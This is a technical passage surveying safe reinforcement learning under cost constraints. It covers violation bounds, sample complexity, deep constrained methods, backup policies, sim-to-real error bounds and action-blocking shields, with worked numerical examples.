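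Liu and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for their algorithm OptPess-PrimalDual, a limit on violation that does not grow with $K$. Their other algorithm, OptPess-LP, avoids violations completely but has to start from a known safe policy. OptPess-PrimalDual only needs to know that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is. It replaces the budget $d$ with a stricter one, $d-\epsilon_k$, and shrinks $\epsilon_k$ at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. The sum of $\epsilon_k$ over all episodes grows with $\sqrt{K}$, fast enough to cancel the $\sqrt{K}$ growth in the other terms of the violation bound.

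That cancellation works only because the paper defines violation as

$$\max\Bigl\{0,\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-d\bigr)\Bigr\}.$$

The maximum is outside the sum, so this measure is signed violation with negative totals rounded up to zero. The 10,000-episode example therefore has zero violation by this measure. The theorem doesn't limit how often or how badly the learner breaks the budget, because cautious episodes late in training can offset dangerous ones early on. The paper's description of the result as bounded violation "during learning" is easy to misread as such a limit.

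The constant is also very large. The proof allows for the maximum overshoot in every episode until $\epsilon_k$ falls below half the strictly safe policy's margin. In the toy problem, with a budget of 5, a strictly safe policy with a cost of 0, and 95% confidence, the paper's formula for $\epsilon_k$ implies that this takes about 70 billion episodes. The algorithm itself may do far better than this bound.

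### Bounds on positive-part violation

Efroni and his co-authors also had a method whose positive-part violation grows with $\sqrt{K}$, but it is slow because it solves a large linear program in every episode. They left open whether a primal-dual method could have positive-part violation that grows more slowly than $K$. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) proved that this is possible in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*.

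Their method damps the oscillation in two ways. A bonus for randomness makes the policy shift gradually between actions when the fine changes, so the van would drift towards tossing a coin. The fine also decays slightly at every step:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the damping, and the algorithm keeps the result between zero and a ceiling. When the fine stops changing, $\lambda_{k+1}=\lambda_k$ and the equation reduces to $J_c(\pi_k)-d=\tau\lambda$. The policy then settles slightly over budget, by an amount proportional to the damping. Strong damping stops the swings but leaves a larger permanent overshoot.

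Müller and his co-authors balance the two by setting $\tau=K^{-1/7}$ and letting the ceiling on the fine grow as $K^{1/14}$. The overshoot per episode is then around $K^{-1/14}$, which adds up to $K^{13/14}$, or about $K^{0.93}$, over $K$ episodes. This limit rules out exceeding the budget by a fixed amount in half of all episodes forever. But the limit on the share of episodes that exceed the budget by at least $\varepsilon$ shrinks only as $K^{-1/14}$, so halving it takes $2^{14}$, or 16,384, times as many episodes.

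They also tested the method on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which actions with high rewards tended to break the constraint. The undamped algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout, while the damped one stabilized. A larger step size made the undamped algorithm's oscillations faster but not smaller. However, the undamped algorithm scored better on the signed measure, so a researcher who used only that measure would have picked the less safe algorithm. They tuned the damping by hand because, with the values from the theorem, the benefit takes many episodes to appear.

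Stradi and colleagues later reduced positive-part violation to $\sqrt{K}$ with an efficient primal-dual method. The penalty is zero if the policy appears to meet the constraint under an optimistic estimate, and otherwise a fixed value high enough that no policy can gain from a violation. To set that value, the designer has to know how far below the limit the safest policy stays.

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) bound total violations by a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes. Their algorithm spends a fixed number of initial episodes finding a strictly safe policy, and may exceed the budget during them. It then mixes that policy into every policy it uses and, with high probability, stays within the budget in every later episode. Violations confined to the start of training are easier to plan for than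 violations spread thinly throughout it.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine a shrinking safety margin with damping. The margin is always at least as large as the learner's remaining error, so late episodes do not have to compensate for early ones. Positive-part violation stays constant apart from logarithmic factors, but the shortfall in reward grows with $K^{5/6}$ rather than $\sqrt{K}$. As in OptPess-PrimalDual, the proof allows the maximum violation through a long initial phase, whose length grows at least as fast as $H^9$. In the experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical one was too cautious. The near-zero violations they measured are encouraging, but the algorithm they tested had almost none of the margin that the proof relies on.

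The table compares these limits. The last column shows whether each proof applies to the final policy or only to an average over training.

| Work | Violation limited | Growth over $K$ episodes | Final policy approaches the best safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and co-authors, primal-dual version | Signed | $\sqrt{K}$ | Not proved |
| Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual | Signed | Constant | Not proved |
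| Müller and colleagues | Positive-part | $K^{0.93}$ | Proved |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Positive-part | $\sqrt{K}$ | Not proved |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2025 | Positive-part | Constant | Not proved |
| Zuo and colleagues | Positive-part | Constant, apart from logarithms | Proved |

### A safe final policy after unrestricted exploration

Vaswani and colleagues analyse learning in a simulator, where the designer can let the learner try everything. Their algorithm samples every action in every state, including the most dangerous ones, the same number of times and uses the results to estimate the transition probabilities. It then computes a policy from the estimated model.

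The guarantee for that policy depends on the model's accuracy, no matter how unsafe the data were. If the model's prediction of the policy's expected cost is off by at most 0.5, a policy that meets a budget of 24.5 in the model meets a budget of 25 in the real environment. Samples of dangerous actions help because the model must accurately predict where those actions lead before the algorithm can avoid them.

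Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove similar results for a learner that has to run whole episodes and cannot jump to a state of its choice. They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the budget at all. In both cases its expected reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that meets the budget. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of training episodes needed is

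$$K_{\text{relaxed}}\approx\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K_{\text{strict}}\approx\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

$S$, $A$ and $H$ are again the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, and each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. The new symbol $\zeta$ is the margin of the safest possible policy, meaning the budget minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Dividing the two formulas gives

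$$\frac{K_{\text{strict}}}{K_{\text{relaxed}}}\approx\left(\frac{H}{\zeta}\right)^2 .$$

For $H=100$ and $\zeta=10$, the ratio is 100. With 20 states, 5 actions and $\varepsilon=10$, relaxed feasibility takes about a million episodes and strict feasibility about 100 million. With a budget of 25, though, the relaxed version's policy could have an expected cost of 35.

The factor $(H/\zeta)^2$ comes from the price of a safety margin. To avoid any violation, the learner aims for a stricter budget, $d-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ covers its estimation error. One way to meet the stricter budget is to run the safest policy in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes and the best policy that meets the original budget in the rest. The safest policy costs $\zeta$ less than the budget, so the mixture has an expected cost of at most

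$$\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\right)d+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,(d-\zeta)=d-\Delta .$$

The reward in an episode is at most $H$, so the mixture loses at most $H\Delta/\zeta$ in reward. Keeping this loss below $\varepsilon/2$ limits the margin to $\Delta=\varepsilon\zeta/(2H)$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.5, so the learner has to estimate costs to within about 0.5 rather than 10. Halving an estimation error takes four times as much data, which is why the required precision is squared in the formula.

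Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so for some problems no algorithm can use fewer samples, even with a simulator. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) find the same ratio between strict and relaxed feasibility in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*. They study problems with very many states that a few known features can describe, and their bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. Loosening the budget slightly, or finding a safer fallback and so increasing $\zeta$, may reduce training more than looking for a better algorithm.

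### What counts as the final policy

Liu, Li and Yang return a mixture of every policy from training, and the user must draw one of them at random for each episode. The mixture's expected cost is the average of their costs, so it exceeds the budget by exactly the signed violation divided by $K$. Signed violation is therefore the right quantity for certifying a mixture, which explains why so many papers use it.

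The 10,000 policies in the earlier example, half with a cost of 0 and half with a cost of 50, form a mixture with an average cost of 25, which exactly meets the budget. The guarantee holds if the operator draws a new policy for every episode. If a manufacturer draws one policy per robot and installs it permanently, half of the robots will run at twice the budget. Installing the last policy from training would be no safer, because an oscillating algorithm may stop on one that exceeds the budget.

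Guarantees for the last policy exist, but they require far more data than guarantees for a mixture of policies. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the upper bound on the number of episodes for small problems from a rate of $\varepsilon^{-14}$ to $\varepsilon^{-6}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and extends the approach to some problems with too many states to list. Halving the permitted error still multiplies the bound by 64, compared with 4 for a mixture, though better proofs may well lower it further.

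### Deep learning in practice

Robots and cars usually need neural networks, which most of these theorems do not cover. Lagrangian methods, one of two common families, add the adjustable fine to an ordinary deep learning algorithm. PPO-Lag, for example, adds it to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). These methods do not guarantee that any particular update will keep the policy within the budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate the constraint while the fine is still adapting.

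Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and co-authors introduced in 2017, tries to respect the budget at every update. It looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the network's parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+b^{\top}\Delta\theta\le d,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta\le\kappa .$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are estimates of how fast reward and cost change with the parameters. The matrix $F$ measures how much the policy's behaviour changes, and $\kappa$ keeps that change small. The first constraint requires the new policy's predicted cost to stay within the budget. Before accepting the update, CPO checks it against local estimates of reward and cost, and shortens the step if necessary.

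The prediction can be wrong because it assumes that cost changes linearly with the policy, which is accurate only for small steps, and because it estimates the current cost from a limited number of episodes. For the policy that crashes in 1% of episodes and has an expected cost of 1, a batch of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of containing no crash, which would make the estimated cost 0. The policy would then appear to meet a budget of 0.5, so CPO would not adjust it to be safer.

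In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei found that approximation errors kept CPO from fully meeting the cost limit on nearly all Safety Gym tasks, while simpler Lagrangian methods came closer by the end of training. In more recent tests by Chemingui and colleagues, CPO's cost stayed close to the limit or above it during training, and the Lagrangian methods persistently exceeded it.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measures how often PPO exceeded the limit during training under three methods of setting the penalty for violations. The standard method adjusts the penalty using only the accumulated violation. PID control, a technique from engineering, also uses the current violation and how fast it is changing. ADRC, the paper's own method, also estimates outside disturbances and corrects for them.

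| Task | Standard fine | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 90% | 85% | 50% |
| CarCircle | 47% | 53% | 21% |
| RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarPush | 58% | 71% | 47% |

These rates vary by 13 to 25 percentage points between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. But even the best method was over the limit about half the time on three of the four tasks. The CarCircle result also shows that the choice of measure matters in practice. ADRC's average cost there was 18.85, which would meet these benchmarks' customary budget of 25. It would therefore have no violation by the signed measure, even though it was over the limit 21% of the time.

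The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) reports a version of positive-part violation, the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the budget. The 10,000-episode example would score 0.5. P3O, which penalises violations, learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks. It also had the largest overshoot on all but one task, and its overshoot averaged more than 100% of the budget on a task with a running humanoid.

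Some newer methods do better. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) introduces CCPO, which reached violation rates below 0.5% on two navigation tasks, CarGoal and DoggoGoal, with rewards close to those of the best alternatives. On CarGoal, the rate fell quickly early in training and stayed low. On DoggoGoal, which uses a four-legged robot, it became low only towards the end, so the rate over the whole of training was higher.

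Comparisons like these usually come from researchers presenting a new method, and the ranking of older methods varies between studies. In tests by Wagner and colleagues, CPO was safer than PPO-Lag, the reverse of the 2019 result. On the PointGoal task, 86% of CPO's episodes were safe, against 47% for PPO-Lag, but CPO's average reward was negative. None of this evidence would justify training a deep constrained method directly on a machine that could hurt someone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that physical systems often still need separate safeguards, both during training and after deployment.

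## Starting from a policy known to be safe

Many projects already have a cautious policy that works, such as a controller that drives a robot slowly. If that policy's expected cost is below the budget, a learner can run it from the first episode and use the remaining margin to look for a better one. This makes it possible to guarantee safety during training, which trial and error alone cannot do.

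### Spending the safety margin

Suppose the safe policy has an expected cost of $c_0$, the budget is $d$, and no episode can cost more than $H$. Before each episode, the learner picks an untested policy with probability $p$ and the safe policy otherwise. Even if the untested policy is as bad as possible, the expected cost is at most $(1-p)c_0+pH$. This stays within the budget as long as

$$p\;\le\;\frac{d-c_0}{H-c_0}.$$

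If the cost budget is 5, the safe policy's cost is 1 and the worst possible cost is 10, the learner can run a completely unknown policy in 44% of episodes. If the worst possible cost is 1,000, the share falls to 0.4%. If the safe policy's cost equals the budget, the share is zero, which is why the theorems require a strictly safe policy.

A learner can do much better than this by using its data. A policy that differs from the safe policy only in a few familiar states cannot be as bad as the worst case.

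### OptPess-LP

Liu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, OptPess-LP, whose inputs include the safe policy and its expected cost. After each episode, it updates its estimates of the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. From these it can calculate a cautious cost for any policy, which adds an allowance for error to the estimated cost of each step:

$$(1+HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}} .$$

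$H$ is now the number of steps per episode, each with a cost of at most 1, and $S$ is the number of states. $N$ counts how often the learner has taken that action in that state at that step. $Z$ grows slowly with the planned number of episodes and the required confidence. The term $HS$ appears because a wrong prediction of the next state can affect the cost of every later step.

The algorithm runs the safe policy until that policy's cautious cost falls below $(d+c_0)/2$, halfway between its true cost and the budget. From then on, it considers every policy with a cautious cost of at most $d$ and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions.

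With a budget of 5 and a safe policy that has a cost of 1, the threshold is 3. At the start, the safe policy's cautious cost is far above 5, so it would fail the test that other policies must pass. The algorithm runs it anyway because the designer knows it is safe. Once its cautious cost drops below 3, at least 2 units of the budget are left, and policies that differ slightly from it start to pass. Running these policies produces new data, which lets more policies pass. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy's cautious cost is ever below its true cost, so every policy the algorithm runs stays within the budget.

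The price is lost reward. The best policy may fail the test for a long time, and the learner has to settle for something closer to the safe policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the main part of the reward lost over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\frac{H^3}{d-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. There is also a one-off loss from the time spent running the safe policy. The algorithm's own formula gives a minimum for that time, since the learner cannot take an action at a given step more than once per episode. For the toy problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, with 10 billion planned episodes and 95% confidence, the numbers are roughly as follows.

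| Safety margin $d-c_0$ | Minimum episodes on the safe policy | Bound on average reward lost per episode, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 million | 0.5 |
| 2 | 156 million | 1 |
| 1 | 625 million | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 billion | 4 |

Halving the margin quadruples the time spent repeating the safe policy and doubles the loss. Even with the largest margin in the table, a robot completing one episode per second would repeat its safe policy for about 15 months before trying anything else. The OptPess-LP result proves that learning without violations is possible, but the algorithm is impractical for a real machine in this form.

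### SOOPER

SOOPER, the algorithm from Wendl and colleagues, decides at every step whether the learner or the backup policy acts. Let $Q(s,a)$ be its pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the learner's proposed action $a$ in state $s$ and following the backup policy from then on. Ignoring discounting, the learner may act if

$$\text{cost so far} + Q(s,a) < d,$$

and otherwise the backup policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has already cost 6. If the estimate is 3, the total is 9 and the learner acts. If it is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the backup policy acts instead.

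SOOPER makes the estimate pessimistic by training several neural networks to predict the next state and adding a penalty wherever their predictions differ. The penalty is large in unfamiliar situations, so the backup policy takes over early. As data accumulate, the predictions differ less often and the learner can act more freely.

When the learner trains in this model, an episode ends as soon as the backup policy would have taken over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup policy would have collected. The learner therefore has an incentive to find trajectories that collect more reward without triggering a handover.

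The safety proof goes step by step. After each action, the learner could switch immediately to the backup policy and keep the expected total within the budget. This works if the next state is nearly predictable, but the proof has a gap when chance plays a large part, because the test averages over the possible next states and the proof then assumes that the state that actually occurs is no worse than the average.

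For example, suppose an action has a 10% chance of causing damage that costs 90 and otherwise costs nothing, and the backup policy also costs nothing. The estimated cost is 9, so the action passes with a budget of 10. If no damage occurs, the cost so far is still 0 and the same action passes again. A learner that tries it up to ten times has a 65% chance of causing damage, and its expected cost is about 59. The theorem's assumptions do not rule out such cases, because they allow noise of any size. One fix would be to deduct the expected extra cost of each risky action from the budget, whether or not damage follows.

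The theorem also places two demanding conditions on the backup policy, in addition to the assumptions already described about noise, smooth dynamics and accurate error bars. The policy must meet the budget in every environment possible under the initial model, and its expected cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best policy within the budget. A controller that is safe only because it never drives fast may fail the second condition. If the learner brings the car up to speed before the backup policy takes over, that policy may be unable to stop it.

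Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the backup policy. They repeated each experiment five times and averaged costs over 128 trajectories. The highest average cost during training stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and SOOPER earned at least about as much reward as any competing method that also stayed within the budget. It also stayed within the budget when random disturbances shifted its actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

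SOOPER trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, with commands sent 60 times per second. The cost of hitting a tyre rose with the car's kinetic energy. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the initial policy's reward while keeping the measured cost within the budget throughout. These results suggest that the gap in the proof did little harm, on average, on these tasks.

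### Where the safe policy comes from

An engineer can often write a simple backup policy by hand, such as a rule that brakes the robot. Wendl and colleagues compared such a rule with a learned policy on a navigation task, after halving the size of the goal to make it harder to find. They gave the braking rule to SAILR, another method that hands over to a backup policy, and initialized SAILR's learner with the learned policy. SAILR stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

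Two other versions learned from scratch, with either the braking rule or the learned policy as backup. Neither succeeded within 200 episodes. A backup policy therefore keeps training safe but doesn't necessarily make it productive. Much of the benefit came from using a competent policy as the learner's starting point.

The starting policy can also come from recorded data. For the race car, Wendl and colleagues collected 25,000 transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and trained a cautious policy on them without further interaction. SOOPER then improved on that policy while staying within the budget. However, the policy that drove the car during data collection came from a simulator, so a simulator was still needed. On a simulated task, the same approach used two million transitions.

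A neural network can also learn to copy recorded demonstrations by a person or an existing controller. But Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that a network fitted to safe data may still give some probability to actions that lead outside the safe states. Their method therefore learns from the recorded data alone and never lets such a copy control the system during training. Such a copy needs testing before it serves as a backup policy.

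### Safe-Support Q-learning

When Lim and colleagues collect new data, the safe policy chooses every action. Their method builds on Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and can learn from actions that another policy chose. This behaviour policy may be mediocre at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for Q-learning to find better ones. Lim and colleagues assume that it never leaves the safe states, so training would contain no unsafe trajectories, but they accept a small chance of unsafe visits in practice.

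A learner that never sees danger has trouble recognising it. No bad outcome has ever lowered its estimate for an untried action, so that action may look better than it is. The method counters this by penalising departures from the behaviour policy. With a finite list of actions, the learned policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where a larger $\lambda$ keeps it closer to the behaviour policy. The symbol $\tilde\pi_b$ stands for a smoothed behaviour policy, which gives every action at least a small probability so that the penalty is always finite.

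Lim and colleagues note that smoothing does not affect safety during training, because the unsmoothed policy collects the data. But smoothing can make the final policy unsafe even when all the training data are safe. Suppose one of four actions is dangerous, the behaviour policy never takes it, and smoothing gives it a probability of 0.25%. Its $Q$ stays at the starting value of zero. If the three safe actions each have a $Q$ of $5\lambda$, the final policy takes the dangerous one about 0.002% of the time. But if the robot loses reward at every step until it finishes, the safe actions may each have a $Q$ of $-5\lambda$. The dangerous action then has the highest $Q$, and the final policy takes it 27% of the time.

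The experiments used two small simulated tasks, FrozenLake and CartPole. FrozenLake is a 16-cell grid, and in CartPole a cart balances a pole. On FrozenLake, the method learned policies that outperformed the behaviour policy. On CartPole with a finite list of actions, it reached the best possible performance, while most competing methods failed or were unstable. At the same reward, it also usually kept the pole closer to upright. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy estimated from data, it was overly cautious and performed poorly. These experiments don't show how the method would perform on a complex machine, where finding a behaviour policy that is both safe and varied is much harder.

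### Training in a simulator

When all the unsafe trials happen in a simulator, the guarantee for the real system depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

One measure of the mismatch is total variation, the largest difference between the probability of any set of next states in the simulator and its probability in reality. If total variation is at most $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the chance of a crash on the next step is 2% in the simulator, the real chance is at most 2.1%, but these errors add up over many steps.

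To see by how much, let $V(s)$ be a policy's expected discounted cost from state $s$ in reality and $\hat V(s)$ its expected discounted cost in the simulator. Each step costs $c(s)$, between 0 and 1, in both. The total cost is the cost of this step plus the discounted cost from the next state $s'$:

$$V(s)=c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')],\qquad \hat V(s)=c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')],$$

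where $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and simulated transition probabilities. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\bigl[V(s')-\hat V(s')\bigr]+\gamma\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\hat V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')]\bigr).$$

Let $D$ be the largest error in any state. The error carried over from the next state is then at most $\gamma D$. The rest is new error from this step. Since $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, a change of $\varepsilon$ in the probabilities moves its average by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

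$$D\le\gamma D+\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 9.9, on a scale where the highest possible cost is 100.

The true maximum is slightly lower, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove. The standard argument adds a full new error at every step, as if probability that had already gone astray could go astray again. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two sets of predictions still overlap. After $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which limits the error to

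$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For the same numbers this is 9.0, and a simple case reaches it exactly. Suppose a machine never fails in the simulator, but in reality has a 0.1% chance per step of breaking down permanently, after which every step costs 1. The policy's cost is then 0 in the simulator and 9.0 in reality.

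The further ahead costs matter, the more a small mismatch can hide. For $\varepsilon=0.001$:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Highest possible cost | Standard bound on the error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |

At $\gamma=0.99$, a designer with a budget of 10 for real cost would have to keep the simulated cost below about 1. With a budget of 5, this method could not certify any policy, however safe it looked in the simulator. A tighter analysis will not help much, since Lobel and Parr's bound is exact. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from changing how simulators are trained.

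### Safe transfer from simulation

Total variation is a poor measure for most physical systems. If a simulator without noise places a robot one millimetre from where it really ends up, the two predictions do not overlap and the total variation is 1, the maximum. *SPiDR* uses the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far the predicted states would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. If moving the state by one unit changes the expected future cost by at most $L$, then

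$$\text{real cost}\;\le\;\text{simulated cost}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average distance}.$$

Suppose a shift of one centimetre can change the future cost by at most 0.1, so $L$ is 10 per metre. With $\gamma=0.99$ and an average error of one millimetre per step, the real cost exceeds the simulated one by at most 0.99. The average covers only the states that the policy visits in the simulator, so a policy can have a better guarantee if it avoids situations that the simulator models badly.

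The usual way to prepare for the gap is domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many simulators with different settings for properties such as friction or motor strength. It typically requires the average cost across them to stay within the budget. This can fail even if every simulator is close to reality. In an example from *SPiDR*, the agent chooses once between two actions and then stays either in a harmless state or in one that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step. With one choice of numbers, the chances of ending up in the costly state are:

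| Action | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| More rewarding | 55% | 60% |
| Less rewarding | 50% | 55% |

With $\gamma=0.99$, a 55% chance gives an expected cost of 54.45. If that is the budget, the more rewarding action stays within it in every simulator, so training selects that action, but its real expected cost is 59.4, which exceeds the budget. Randomisation cannot reveal the error because every simulator underestimates the cost.

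SPiDR adds a penalty to each step's cost to account for the gap between simulator and reality. Measuring that gap takes real data, so the algorithm instead predicts the next state with several simulators that have different settings, and bases the penalty on how much the predictions differ. The theorem guarantees that the real cost stays within the budget if the penalty is at least as large as the true gap. The guarantee therefore depends on the designer varying the right properties widely enough. If none of the simulators includes wet floors, for example, their predictions may be close to each other and still be wrong.

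The hardware tests support the approach. On a race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's policies met it in both. On the car they also earned more reward, because the less cautious policies often overshot the target. On the four-legged robot, RAMU, a competing method designed for uncertain dynamics, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The cost measurements came from five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot. That is enough to show a large difference between methods but not to rule out rare accidents, since a failure rate of 25% remains plausible even after ten safe trials out of ten.

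Other recent work uses data to narrow or measure the gap. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes each environment by a short list of numbers and estimates that list for the real system. The proof assumes that the policy meets the budget in every environment covered by training, and that the real environment is one of them. Under these assumptions, the real cost is at most the budget plus a term proportional to the estimation error. The real cost can therefore exceed the budget, so a designer who wants to meet the budget must train with a lower one.

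*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the simulator's average error for each state and action, with a stated confidence. This is more useful than a single limit for the whole system, because a simulator may be accurate at low speed and unreliable at high speed. The confidence applies to each state variable separately, so with six variables at 99% each, the guaranteed confidence that all six limits hold at once is only 94%.

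A policy may also keep performing its task after transfer from simulation even though the assumption behind its safety no longer holds. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives this as a reason to include the reality gap in the safety argument. For example, a robot arm whose real motors stop more slowly than the simulated ones might still pick up every object, so its success rate would not show that it can no longer stop in time to avoid a person's hand.

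Training in simulation can be combined with cautious learning on the real system. In simulated benchmarks, Wendl and colleagues trained backup policies with SPiDR, then let SOOPER learn under changed dynamics. On one navigation task, they prepared three backup policies for gaps in dynamics of different sizes, each cautious enough for its gap. The three performed differently at the start, but SOOPER reached the best performance from all of them without exceeding the budget.

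## Blocking unsafe actions during training with a shield

A shield, which control engineers call a safety filter, checks every action before the machine executes it and blocks or replaces those that are too risky. SOOPER, for example, switches to a backup policy when an episode's budget runs low. The learning algorithm trains a task policy, which proposes actions. The machine runs the executed policy, which is the task policy combined with its shield. A training-time guarantee must hold for the executed policy, even if the task policy still proposes unsafe actions.

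### Building a shield

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes TempestPy, a software library that builds a shield from a model of the environment, a set of forbidden states and a threshold. The model covers only what matters for safety. For a delivery robot, it would include position, speed and nearby obstacles, but not which parcel the robot is carrying.

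The library calculates the risk of every action in every state. This is the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state if the robot takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\min_{a}\,\text{risk}(s,a).$$

$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V$ is 1 in a forbidden state. $V$ can also be 1 in an infeasible state, so the shield can block the actions that lead there.

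Suppose a robot can pass a stairwell along its edge or down the middle of the corridor. Along the edge, it has a 10% chance of reaching a wet patch, where even the safest behaviour leads to a fall 20% of the time, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Down the middle, it has a 1% chance of reaching a spot where the chance of a fall is 5%, so the risk is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. With a risk threshold of 0.01, the shield blocks the edge and allows the middle.

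If the designer lowers the threshold to 0.0001, neither action passes. The robot still has to do something, so TempestPy allows the action with the lowest risk. The robot then goes down the middle, at a risk five times the threshold. A threshold therefore limits risk only in states where some action can meet it.

### Masking and correction

A pre-shield masks unsafe actions before the learner chooses, so it requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a mask. A post-shield lets the learner choose freely and then replaces any action whose risk is too high, so it works with any algorithm. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action that the learner currently rates highest.

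Both kinds of shield execute only allowed actions, so the choice between them mainly affects learning. Pranger and Könighofer warn that correcting actions can bias the learning signal. For example, the learner may propose the edge and the shield may send the robot down the middle instead. If the algorithm then credits the reward to the edge, the task policy learns to prefer the edge. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording the action that the machine executed. The learner then has no data on blocked actions, which matters if someone later removes the shield.

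### Shielded and unshielded training in MiniGridSafe

Pranger and Könighofer compared training with and without a pre-shield in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds, and averaged the results over five runs.

| | Slippery cliff | Patrolling opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A 10% chance of slipping on sloping tiles near lava | An opponent that catches the agent |
| Threshold | 0.01 or 0.001 | 0 |
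| With the shield | High reward early in training; few falls | Quickly learned to reach the goal; kept avoiding the opponent |
| Without the shield | Reasonable reward; falls throughout training | Low reward; captures kept accumulating |

In the cliff world, it would have been hard to tell from the unshielded agent's reward that the agent was still falling into the lava. In the other world, the shield also helped the agent learn its task, because the agent did not have to discover by trial and error how to avoid the opponent. The opponent followed a fixed route, but the shield's model allowed for any move, so the protection did not depend on predicting the route.

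These conditions favour a shield because the software generates the model directly from the grid world, so the two match exactly. TempestPy also has to list every state, which limits it to small problems.

### Risk over a whole run

A shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows an action with a risk of 0.001 at every step. If a run has 1,000 such steps, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, the same as for 1,000 episodes that each carry a risk of 0.001.

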